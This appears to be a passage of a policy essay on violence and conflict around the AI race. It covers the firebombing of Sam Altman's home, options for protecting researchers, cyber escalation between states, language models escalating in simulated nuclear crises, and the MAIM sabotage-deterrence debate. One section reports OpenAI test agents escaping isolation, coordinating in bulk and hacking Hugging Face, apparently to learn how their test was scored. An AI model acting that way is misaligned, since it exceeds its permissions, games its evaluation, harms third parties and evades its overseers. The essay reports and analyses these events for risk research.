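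Officials have not said whether Altman was at home. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) alleges that Moreno-Gama admitted in the document to trying to kill Altman and called on others to commit similar crimes.

The writings of the suspect in the attack on Sam Altman suggest that he feared AI itself and the race to build it, rather than any particular country. *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’* (Ticong, 2026) quotes posts in which he called the direction of AI "a race to the grave" and wrote that it was "time to actually act".

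California charged Moreno-Gama with the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, among other crimes, and he could face 19 years to life in prison. The federal government charged him separately with trying to destroy property and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a term that in American law includes firebombs. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026).

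The defendant's lawyer, Diamond Ward, called the attack "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported in July that Ward said the defendant had been suffering from acute psychosis and was receiving treatment. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. If Ward is right about the psychosis, the case is weak evidence of how an ordinary opponent of AI might behave.

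On 6 April someone fired 13 rounds at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". On 12 April a shot from a passing car hit Altman's home. Police arrested two people, but it was unclear whether they had fired at the house deliberately, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire* (2026). Nothing reported so far shows that this shooting was related to AI.

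Threats had already affected ordinary staff. Hoodline's *Alleged Threat Sends OpenAI's Mission Bay HQ Into Lockdown* (2025) reports that OpenAI told employees to stay inside one Friday in November 2025 after a former activist allegedly threatened them. WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* adds that the company told people to take off their badges when they left and not to wear clothes with its logo. OpenAI's security team saw no sign of an active threat at the time.

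### How the race feeds private violence

A government trying to win the AI race wants to slow its rival while its own researchers carry on, whereas a private attacker who fears that AI will cause human extinction may want everyone to stop. The government would choose people whose loss would hold up the work, while a private attacker is more likely to choose someone famous, even if the company could easily continue without them. Governments can threaten to retaliate against one another or agree on limits, but neither does much to restrain a person acting alone.

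The race may make individuals more likely to attack AI researchers and executives. Companies can justify hurrying by saying that slowing down would let a rival win. The race also gives governments a reason to refuse the demands of the companies' opponents. A person who believes that AI could kill everyone may then conclude that protest and voting are useless.

In *Beyond Misuse*, an article in the US Military Academy journal CTC Sentinel, terrorism researcher Yannick Veilleux-Lepage (2026) argues that violence over a new technology has tended to follow when people see concrete harm and no legitimate way to remedy it. He thinks AI adds an "accountability gap" because it can harm people without anyone having clearly decided to do so. For example, a company's software might reject someone's claim for benefits because of choices that engineers made months earlier without knowing anything about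 that person. The victim may then direct their anger at whoever is visible, such as an executive, a researcher or a local politician who approved a data centre.

This explanation fits anger about lost jobs or unfair decisions better than it fits the attack on Altman's home. A person who fears that AI companies will cause human extinction already has someone to blame, since the companies openly say what they are building. Veilleux-Lepage does include fear for civilisation among the grievances that could lead to violence, along with the belief that existing institutions cannot deal with the danger. He also considers attacks from inside the industry, by workers displaced by automation or by AI developers who have come to think their work is wrong.

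Veilleux-Lepage's article presents a theory based on historical comparisons, such as the mail bombs that Theodore Kaczynski sent to scientists and airline executives, and he does not claim to predict how often attacks will happen. A few incidents in one month could be the start of a pattern or a coincidence. He also warns against treating scepticism about AI as a sign of extremism. Many of the complaints are legitimate, and a government that treated them as a security threat would close off the peaceful options he thinks prevent violence.

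### The dispute over rhetoric

Groups that warn about AI's dangers quickly condemned the attack on Altman's home. Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, said violence and intimidation have no place in the debate. PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of the most powerful systems, said Moreno-Gama had never had a role in the group. He had posted 34 messages on its public forum over about two years. PauseAI found no explicit call for violence in them, though it had flagged one as ambiguous, according to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026).

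A co-founder of the protest group Stop AI said that a man had asked on its forum whether he could discuss violence against the founders of AI companies. Moderators told him that this would get him banned, and he never came back, according to *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures* (2026), an AFP article published by Dawn. In the same article, the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues that talk of extinction radicalises vulnerable people. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI, called the rhetoric of people who want to pause or stop AI "out of control". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, also blamed inflammatory talk from "doomers", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

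Critics of the AI safety movement have a serious point about how a belief in imminent extinction could affect someone. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* explains that a radicalised young man might see burning down a company's headquarters as the lesser of two evils if he thought it would save the human race. But violence would not achieve that goal. Killing an executive would not stop that executive's company, let alone its competitors in the United States and China, and it would discredit the people asking for safer development.

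It would also be strange to blame only protesters for raising the risk of extinction from AI, since Altman himself signed a 2023 statement that called reducing it a global priority. After the attack he wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". It is reasonable to ask people not to call individuals murderers or encourage others to confront them at home. But asking people not to discuss whether AI could cause extinction would prevent debate about a danger that many researchers take seriously, and might convince a few people that nobody will listen.

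There is too little evidence to say how much the rhetoric contributed to this attack. Moreno-Gama did talk about extinction, but so do many people who have never harmed anyone, and his lawyer attributes his actions to mental illness. Mauro Lubrano, who studies extremism directed against technology, thinks "lone wolf" is a misleading description of such attackers because they belong to online communities. The moderators' warning shows that people in these communities can also discourage violence.

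### What protection would cost

Some executives already have bodyguards, and the head of executive security at one American firm told AFP that interest from technology companies had clearly risen. Frazier is more worried about lesser-known experts and small start-ups that cannot afford bodyguards, and he suggests three ways for the American government to help.

The most ambitious proposal is a voluntary programme modelled on witness protection, in which federal marshals guard people and can move them to a new city. Frazier estimates that witness protection costs a little more than $80,000 per person per year, so protecting 1,000 experts would cost about $80 million a year, less than one of the signing bonuses that Altman described. But witness protection is cheap partly because nobody knows where the witness is. Researchers who kept their names and jobs would need guards. Keeping one guard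 on duty at all times takes at least four full-time employees. Assuming each employee costs $100,000 a year, this would cost about $400,000 per expert, or $400 million for 1,000. That is still tiny compared with what the largest American technology companies spend on computing clusters.

The larger harm would be to people's freedom. Few researchers would want to change their names or leave their homes because of a kind of attack that no state is known to have attempted. A voluntary programme might later become a condition of working on the most advanced models, and foreign-born researchers would probably face the most pressure to join. Frazier also admits that moving experts to the same city would make them easier to find.

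His second proposal, paying AI companies to improve their own security, would intrude less on employees' lives. Companies could extend the protection their executives have to junior staff who receive threats. However, taxpayers would be subsidising some of the richest companies in the world, which can easily afford to guard their employees. The money would do more good at universities and small start-ups.

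The third and cheapest proposal is for AI companies to share information about threats and foreign travel with the FBI, the Secret Service and the Department of Homeland Security. Frazier recognises that this would work only if researchers trusted the agencies not to misuse the information. He recalls Nikolai Vavilov, a Soviet geneticist whose own government was keeping a file on him by 1929 and arrested him in 1940. The reports about DeepSeek's passports suggest a milder version of the same problem, in which an employer or a state treats researchers as assets to be controlled. To reduce the risk of misuse, a company could report specific threats without handing over a list of everyone's movements, and an independent body could check how the agencies used the information.

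Sharing information about specific threats is the best of these options for now, because it costs little and would help against both foreign agents and private attackers. Bodyguards for the best-known executives are also reasonable after April's attack, but they might lead an attacker to choose someone with less protection. The Soufan Center (2026), which studies security threats, notes that Veilleux-Lepage also considers what may happen as technology executives strengthen their security. Gibson's case shows that people outside AI laboratories may also need help from the police. Most local councilmen have no company to pay for guards and no secrets that a rival state would want.

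## How an attack could grow into a wider conflict

A firebomb attack by a private citizen usually ends in an arrest and a trial. A foreign government's attack on an AI developer could escalate much further, because the developer's government can retaliate and the attacker can retaliate in turn. Escalation from the first break-in to a war usually takes five steps, and could stop at any of them: discovery, attribution, a judgement about intent, a response and a counter-response.

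### From a break-in to armed conflict

An American AI developer might find unfamiliar software in the system that controls a data centre's cooling. Nobody could retaliate before this discovery, and some intruders stay hidden for years. In February 2024, the American government said that a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, which China denied. The developer might also keep quiet about the software, to protect its reputation or to watch what the intruder does next, and the conflict would then go no further for now.

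If the developer does tell the government, investigators will compare the attack's software and servers with those used in earlier attacks. Attribution can take months, which allows time for anger to subside, and the evidence may never be good enough for a public accusation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) lists public attribution among the actions that leaders cannot easily reverse, because they want to stay credible and avoid looking weak.

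Slow attribution does not always calm a crisis. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven games in which players acted as American policymakers. In the scenario, China stirred up anger over AI and lost jobs, then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players struggled to decide who was responsible in time to respond, because protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attacks were so mixed together.

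A government that has identified an intruder must still judge whether the aim is spying or sabotage, because both begin with the same kind of access. American officials concluded that Volt Typhoon was preparing for sabotage partly because its targets, such as water and transport systems, held little that a spy would want. That reasoning would not work for an AI developer, which has both secrets worth stealing and equipment worth destroying. If the government expects sabotage rather than spying, it may feel that it has to act first.

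Most disputes over hacking stop when the victim chooses a mild response. In 2020, Russian intelligence broke into the networks of several American government agencies by tampering with software made by SolarWinds. One senator called this virtually a declaration of war, but the United States responded with sanctions and expelled ten diplomats. A cyberattack can also take the place of a military strike. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off air strikes, and American hackers reportedly attacked Iranian computer systems instead.

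A harsher response could provoke a counter-response. The rival's leaders might not know what their own hackers had done, so the retaliation could look to them like an unprovoked attack. It could also do more damage than intended, for example by cutting off power to a hospital. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a government that has suffered a cyberattack on its infrastructure or armed forces may use physical force to restore control or deter further interference. Israel set at least one precedent in May 2019, when it bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas's hackers, although the two sides were already exchanging fire. Either government can still end the exchange by not responding to the latest attack, which is easier if the public has not heard about it.

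### How often cyberattacks have led to war

The record of state hacking is fairly reassuring. A 2014 study by the political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness found that only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states used cyber operations against each other between 2001 and 2011. *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), by Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen, counted 272 documented operations between rivals from 2000 to 2016, none of which is known to have started a war.

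If each of those 272 operations had carried a 1% risk of starting a war, the chance of at least one war would have been more than 90%. The average risk was therefore probably lower than 1%. The count leaves out operations that nobody discovered or made public, but those did not start wars either.

People also seem to judge a cyberattack less harshly than other attacks that do the same damage. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how their country should respond to a hypothetical attack. Respondents were less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear attack with similar effects. A president, who would have access to secret intelligence and might be seeking re-election, might choose differently from the public.

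War games with more expert players had similar results. Schneider found that players in games held at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016 hesitated to use cyberattacks early in a crisis and to answer them with military force. Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer then ran an experiment with 580 players, published in 2023 as *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. Each team led a country in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. Some teams had a cyber weapon that could disable the rival's nuclear command system, some learned that their own system was vulnerable, and others had both the weapon and the vulnerability, or neither.

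The greater danger in that experiment came from teams that had the cyber weapon, because overconfidence in it encouraged them to plan more aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces. Fear of being hacked did not make teams rush to use nuclear weapons, though teams that felt vulnerable were more inclined to let junior commanders or machines launch weapons. The finding about overconfidence suggests that the leader in an AI race is worth watching at least as closely as the follower, and Burdette and Demelash's work on AGI monopolies suggests the same.

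### Whether an AI race would be different

Few of the cyber operations in these datasets threatened a great power's position in the world, but an operation that decided who reached superintelligence first might. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five steps has a 50% chance of leading to the next, and the last has a 50% chance of leading to war. An intrusion would then have about a 3% chance (0.5⁵) of ending in war. If higher stakes raised the chance at each step to 80%, the chance of war would be about 33%. The true figures so far must be much lower than either, but a moderate increase at every step can still make war much more likely.

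If leaders believed the rival was about to win, this would mainly affect the later steps. With only weeks to act, they could not wait months to find out who was behind an attack. They would also have more reason to assume the worst about an intruder's intentions. Sanctions take years to hurt, so they would look useless against a rival that expected to be too far ahead by then for them to matter.

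RAND exercises in 2025 gave some evidence of this. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article, describes six sessions in which experts and some former senior officials played the American president's closest security advisers. In the scenario, China had built an AI that finds and repairs weaknesses in software, and American spies were rapidly losing their long-standing access to Chinese networks because of it. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American banks, factories and telecoms companies, and the evidence pointed to Beijing but did not prove it was responsible.

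Many participants wanted to sabotage the Chinese AI, or to use their remaining access before it disappeared. Some raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several described the situation as "use-it-or-lose-it" because they feared a lasting shift in power more than retaliation, which is the commitment problem on a scale of days. Participants also knew very little about what the Chinese system could do, or how far comparable American models had got.

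All the players took the American side, so the exercise offers evidence of how the United States might respond, but not of how China would answer. The designers also made the shift in power sudden, and a week of attacks on American companies would anger most governments even without an AI race.

Another game does include players on the Chinese side. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, which typically has four teams playing technology companies and governments, such as those of China and the United States. In the game, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from "deploying radically transformative AI". The game's developers say this worry has grown over time. Games like this can't show much more precisely how often governments would use force, because the players don't suffer the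 consequences of losing a war.

RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (April 2026) introduces Breakwater, a game in which one side might attack the other's AI industry to secure its own lead or to keep the other from reaching AGI first. RAND designed the game to study when competitors would resort to cyberattacks or military force, how beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable.

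RAND appropriately presents its lessons from Breakwater as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays. A few plays can reveal a path to war that nobody had thought of, but they cannot show how likely it is. To estimate that, researchers would have to repeat the game many times and change one thing at a time, such as whether players believe the leader is six months or three years ahead.

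### Language models in simulated crises

Language models can play a crisis game hundreds of times at little cost, and governments may come to ask them for advice in real crises. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models run simulated countries and found that all of them tended to escalate, in rare cases as far as nuclear weapons. Developers have since replaced those models. In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London reported simulations in which newer models played leaders of nuclear-armed states. In 95% of them, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield.

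Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, think the models' training text is partly responsible. Writing about nuclear strategy covers threats and deterrence much more than how to back down.

War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* suggests instead that the objective matters more than the model's character. In its war game, AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. They avoided war, and did so again when one country received new tactical nuclear weapons. In a third version, that country was told to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear war followed. But each version was run only a few times, and the game also differed from Payne's in letting players write their own moves instead of choosing from a list. The article acknowledges that it is unclear which difference mattered.

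If a model's advice depends mainly on the objective it is given, an AI race is a worrying setting, because politicians already talk about winning it. An official who asked a model how to win a dispute over AI might get more dangerous advice than one who asked how to settle it.

Caution does not guarantee peace either. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) compared an AI with human experts as advisers to an American president in a simulated crisis over Taiwan. The human team acted aggressively from early on, and China backed down. The AI was more measured, and China invaded. One simulated crisis is far too little evidence to show that acting aggressively works, and the AI used is more than two years old.

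Results also vary widely between simulations. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, ran an AI-driven simulation of a war over Taiwan, and in one set of runs the United States used nuclear weapons first in only about 5% of cases. Payne's 95% counts use by either side, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but such a wide gap suggests that a simulation's design largely determines its result. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* said that researchers had done little to test the claim that AI makes war more likely. These experiments begin to test it, but they examine how models play a game rather than how a president would use their advice.

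### An attack nobody ordered

An AI agent, a model that can take actions on a computer, may attack a foreign system without instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack when they broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, investigated and published its findings in August. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored. AI agents have also gained access to an Australian government portal.

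The Hugging Face attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. For nine days after the attack began, OpenAI could not have explained it correctly, even to its own government.

The break-in at Hugging Face did not start an international conflict, because both companies were American. If the agents had broken into a Chinese developer or ministry instead, investigators in Beijing would have seen hundreds of coordinated attackers working from an American company's computers. Patell and Guest's evidence suggests that Chinese military researchers already regard such companies as part of American state power. An explanation that the agents were looking for information about their test scores would have seemed a poor excuse, particularly if it came more than a week late.

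Washington could have said truthfully that it had ordered nothing. Under international law, a state is not usually responsible for what a private company does unless it directed the company or later adopted the act as its own. But Beijing would have to believe the denial. OpenAI allowed outsiders to investigate the Hugging Face break-in and publish their findings, which would help. It might be much less willing to show a Chinese investigator the same records, since they could contain details of its most capable models. (In September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents.)

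A government that ordered an attack could blame a malfunctioning AI agent, and each real malfunction would make that claim easier to believe. Victims might then excuse deliberate attacks or retaliate for accidents.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, used an exercise to test how American policymakers might respond to a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents that nobody controlled. In four runs, participants recommended incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. For example, a government that blamed a rogue AI would probably want China's help in stopping it, and could hardly ask for that help while attacking Chinese networks.

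Many participants doubted that the United States could do much about such an attack if the agents had spread as widely as the scenario assumed. That part of the exercise goes well beyond the Hugging Face case, in which OpenAI moved to contain its agents once it identified them.

### Taiwan

Taiwan connects the AI race to an older dispute. China claims the island as its territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. The United States sells Taiwan weapons but deliberately doesn't say whether it would fight to defend the island. Because TSMC's chip factories are there, a blockade or invasion begun for reasons unrelated to AI would also interrupt the supply of new chips to American AI developers.

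A Chinese government that feared losing the AI race might see a blockade of Taiwan as a way to slow the United States. American export controls could make this more tempting, because China would lose less from a halt in Taiwan's chip production if it were already receiving few of the best chips. The United States might be more willing to fight for Taiwan if it thought the future of AI depended on the island's chip factories.

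But a blockade would be a slow way to win. Even if it stopped all growth in American computing power, and Chinese developers doubled theirs every year with chips made at home, they would still need four years to close the 16-fold gap that IFP estimates. China also uses chips made in Taiwan, including Nvidia's H200s. In the Intelligence Rising games, disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI development without stopping it and made the situation less stable.

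Capturing the factories would probably not give China working production lines. The factories rely on foreign machines, spare parts and engineers, and fighting could easily ruin them. In 2021, the scholars Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan should threaten to destroy its own chip factories if China invaded, to make the island less attractive. The proposal depends on chips being an important part of China's motive. Beijing had claimed Taiwan for decades before TSMC existed, so losing the factories seems unlikely to change its mind.

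Chips are more likely to make a Taiwan crisis worse than to cause one. Disputes over hacking can also become tied to the dispute over Taiwan. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials at a private meeting in Geneva had indirectly linked hacking such as the Volt Typhoon intrusions to American support for Taiwan. If American officials found an intruder in an AI data centre during a Chinese naval exercise near the island, they would have to decide whether the intruder was trying to steal a model or preparing for a war.

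### Less time to decide

AI can speed up a crisis because it analyses data faster than people can, and its users may come to expect decisions at the same speed. The Federation of American Scientists considers this the most important way current AI affects stability between nuclear powers. Leaders in a hurry consult fewer people and check less of what they hear. They may also trust a computer's answer because it looks authoritative and they have no time to question it. If each side expects the other to move fast, waiting can feel dangerous or look weak.

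A false alarm in September 1983 shows why time to think can matter. A Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the report was false, partly because the system showed only a handful of missiles and he expected a real American attack to involve far more.

An alarm can be much more frightening in a crisis than in calm times. Suppose that a warning system detects every real attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. In calm times, leaders might put the chance of an attack on any given day at one in a million, so an alarm would be only about 0.1% likely to be real. In a crisis, they might put the chance at one in 100, and the same alarm would be about 91% likely to be real.

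The leaders could then check a second, independent system that has the same rate of false alarms and misses one real attack in 100. If it detected nothing, the chance that the attack is real would fall from 91% to about 9%. That could change their decision, but only if they had time to check. A missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between the United States and China, and part of that time passes before anyone can tell a leader.

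An AI race could worsen both parts of this calculation. A government that thought its rival's AI was close to finding its missile submarines would consider an attack more likely even before any alarm sounded. If hackers might have tampered with the second system, its silence would also be less reassuring. But AI could also reduce the danger by comparing many sensors quickly, which could leave leaders more time to think, if they used that time to check the alarm.

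Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a rule. The agreement also leaves open how much those people may rely on AI for their information. Human control would have been much less useful in 1983 if the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had been required to trust the satellite warning of an American attack, which he correctly judged to be false.

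## Mutual sabotage as deterrence

Fear of sabotage could start a conflict over AI, but some writers think it could also prevent one. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which rivals would deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that sought it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND, who opposes MAIM, says it is probably the most widely discussed answer to the danger of war on the way to superintelligence.

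### An earlier proposal to use force

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had proposed using force against AI projects two years earlier. He wrote in TIME in 2023 that governments should agree to a moratorium on frontier AI development, and that signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement violated it. He was addressing governments and did not call on individuals to attack anyone.

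David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), points out that such a plan assumes outsiders can recognise a certain level of AI progress, and that stopping a project there would prevent smarter-than-human AI. MAIM assumes much the same. But Yudkowsky wanted governments to agree on a treaty first and use force to uphold it, whereas under MAIM rivals need no treaty and each can decide for itself when the other has gone too far.

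### Why a bid for dominance would invite sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a state to disable a rival's AI project that is about to build superintelligence rather than wait, because the state's survival is at risk whether or not the rival can control the AI. A rival that keeps control could dominate every other country, and if it loses control, the AI could endanger everyone. The fear of domination is the commitment problem again, but the fear of an accident would give the state a reason for sabotage even if it trusted its rival's intentions.

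MAIM is meant above all to deter an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully automated AI research that could set off an intelligence explosion. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a recursion could quickly turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. They therefore take little comfort from China being only months behind the United States.

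A state that decided to interfere could climb a ladder of increasingly severe measures:

- spying on the rival's project to learn how far it has got;
- covert sabotage, such as secretly spoiling a training run;
- open cyberattacks, for example on a data centre's cooling;
- physical attacks on data centres;
- wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present physical attacks as a last resort. According to Abecassis, starting with a mild attack gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether that attack is enough before trying a harsher one.

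Oscar Delaney has drawn up a more alarming list of possible attacks for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). He puts repeated assassinations of leading AI researchers between unattributed sabotage and missile strikes, and nuclear attacks at the top. He thinks more severe attacks are less likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja think a racing country could not currently prevent such attacks. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Most developers have weak security. A powerful state could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A country could try to fix these weaknesses, but that would take time and money it needed for the race.

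### Conditions for stability

Hendrycks and Khoja admit that unplanned sabotage would be dangerous, so *Superintelligence Strategy* adds conditions. Rivals should tell one another which projects they would attack and how they would escalate. They should build data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill few civilians, and should not attack data centres that only run consumer services. They should also accept checks on one another, such as chip location verification and AI-assisted inspections of data centres.

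One surprising condition is that countries should avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. In 1972, during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, partly so that neither would feel safe enough to strike first. Under MAIM, countries would leave their most valuable AI projects exposed for a similar reason.

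That conflicts with ordinary security advice. Delaney notes that someone who favoured MAIM might not want developers to reach Level 5, the RAND security level meant to stop the most capable states. Developers could still aim for the lower levels. But it is hard to leave a weakness that only a responsible government will find, and a government that can break in to sabotage a model can probably also steal it.

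### What is happening and what should happen

The argument for MAIM contains a description and a recommendation, which are easy to confuse. The description is that rivals can and will sabotage a bid for AI dominance, so such bids are already dangerous to make. The recommendation is that governments should keep their projects vulnerable and make the threat of sabotage more orderly. Someone could accept the description but reject the recommendation, for example because they expect sabotage but want to prevent it.

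*Superintelligence Strategy* says that MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, MAIM's proponents make the weaker claim that they "expect it will become the default regime" as nations recognize the possibility.

The weaker form fits the evidence better. The United States and China can probably disrupt each other's AI projects already, but deterrence also requires the threatened country to know about the threat and believe it. Neither government has announced that it would attack the other's data centres to stop superintelligence. Abecassis asks why, if the logic is so strong, there have not already been threats or sabotage beyond export controls. One reason may be that no government yet thinks its rival is close enough to superintelligence. Barnett and Scher consider a regime of threatened sabotage a possible default,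 but they are very unsure how likely or stable it would be.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither side dares to launch a nuclear attack because the other would retaliate with devastating force. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features they think make MAD effective, and find that MAIM lacks or may lack them.

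| Nuclear deterrence | Wildeford and Delaney on MAIM |
|---|---|
| A nuclear attack crosses a clear line | AI advances gradually, so there is no such line |
| Each side can see missiles coming | A country may hide its data centres, or outsiders may misjudge its AI |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI could imitate another country's methods |
| The victim can still strike back | It is unclear whether it could |
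| Retaliation is almost certain to do terrible damage | Sabotage may fail, and the victim can rebuild |
| Weapons do not launch themselves | People could lose control of advanced AI |
| Both sides understand the situation | Few people understand MAIM yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that some of these comparisons do not apply, because under MAIM a state disrupts a project before it becomes dangerous, so nobody has to survive an attack in order to retaliate. They also say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because sabotage can stop a project even if the victim does not know who did it.

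They are right about the direct effect of sabotage. But they also want the first, milder attacks to serve as a warning to a rival that it has crossed a line. If a developer cannot tell a foreign attack from a technical fault, or blames the wrong country, the attack fails as a warning. A saboteur would have to reveal itself to send the warning, and so lose the protection of secrecy.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is discouraging, because years of sabotage did not persuade Iran to stop enriching uranium, and the United States and Israel later bombed the country in two wars. Unlike China and the United States, Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

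Mazarr has a more basic objection. In his view, the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could strike first without suffering retaliation, whereas MAIM makes striking first the normal way to keep order. He would rather make the AI industry harder to cripple, as would Frelinger and Mueller (2026) in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*.

### When the threat of sabotage deters

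A simple, illustrative model shows how effective sabotage would have to be to deter a race. A government is deciding whether to race to build superintelligence. If it races, it loses *L* if a rival detects and stops the project, which happens with probability *x*, and gains *G* otherwise. If it doesn't race, it gets 0. The expected value of racing is therefore (1 − *x*)*G* − *xL*, so the government holds back only if *x* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*).

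Suppose *G* is 10 and *L* is 5. To deter the government, the chance of being stopped, *x*, must then exceed 10/15, or about 0.67. But the rival has to notice the project and sabotage it successfully. If it has a 0.7 chance of noticing and a 0.6 chance of succeeding once it has noticed, *x* is only 0.42. Racing is worth 0.58 × 10 − 0.42 × 5 = 3.7, so the government races.

Better intelligence alone would not change this, because *x* would rise only to 0.6 even if the rival was certain to notice. To reach the threshold, the rival would need about an 82% chance of noticing and an 82% chance of succeeding.

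The rival could instead threaten greater harm. With *x* at 0.42, *L* would have to be about 13.8, nearly three times as large. If losing the project accounts for only 5 of that, the rest must come from other harm, such as attacks on other industries. Abecassis reaches the same conclusion without the numbers. He argues that MAIM starts as deterrence by denial, which is often the more stable kind, but that sabotage is too unreliable for denial to work. MAIM's supporters would then have to rely on punishment, which is more likely to escalate.

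The model assumes that a government compares only average returns. Abecassis notes that leaders are often more cautious, and might give up a project with a good average return if it carried a high risk of failure or war. But leaders who thought their country's survival depended on winning might accept worse odds.

### Whether rivals can see enough

MAIM requires each country to know roughly how close the other is to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that they can. Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest to count, but a new algorithm or a more efficient way of learning from data can matter just as much. His example is DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. Progress could also come too fast for spies to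 report in time, and from any of a dozen or more American companies, some with several sites.

Spying also creates tension, because a spy who can judge how advanced a model is may also be able to copy it. The country being spied on cannot tell whether its rival is monitoring the race or stealing the model to get ahead. A country that fears sabotage has good reason to hide or misrepresent its progress.

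False alarms and missed attempts could both be disastrous. In one of Arnold's examples, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service, and the United States mistakes this for a dash for superintelligence and attacks. In another, American spies miss a new kind of model and China gets superintelligence first. Suppose a rival attempts a recursion in 10 years out of every 100, and observers detect seven of the 10 attempts but also raise a false alarm in nine of the other 90 years. More than half of their alarms (nine of 16) would then be false. False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a country that expects sabotage whatever it does has less reason to hold back.

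Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the risk of conflict, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They add that governments will not open their data centres to inspection without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage gives them one. Rivals could rely on espionage at first and move to inspections later.

Abecassis thinks this is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to secure inspections, but without inspections a government may not know when to carry out the threat. The only solution he sees is to threaten targets that are easier to identify, such as ordinary data centres or assets unrelated to AI. He calls this a kind of blackmail without clear precedent, which states would have reason to resist.

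The reply answers only part of the objection. Espionage may reveal enough while frontier projects are huge and poorly protected, so deterrence could begin without inspections. But deterrence would become less reliable as security improved or developers learned to do more with less equipment. A defender of MAIM, commenting below Wildeford and Delaney's post, conceded that limited visibility makes MAIM less stable than MAD. Frightened governments would face the same uncertainty without MAIM, but under MAIM they would have a declared policy of acting on it.

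### Where to draw the line

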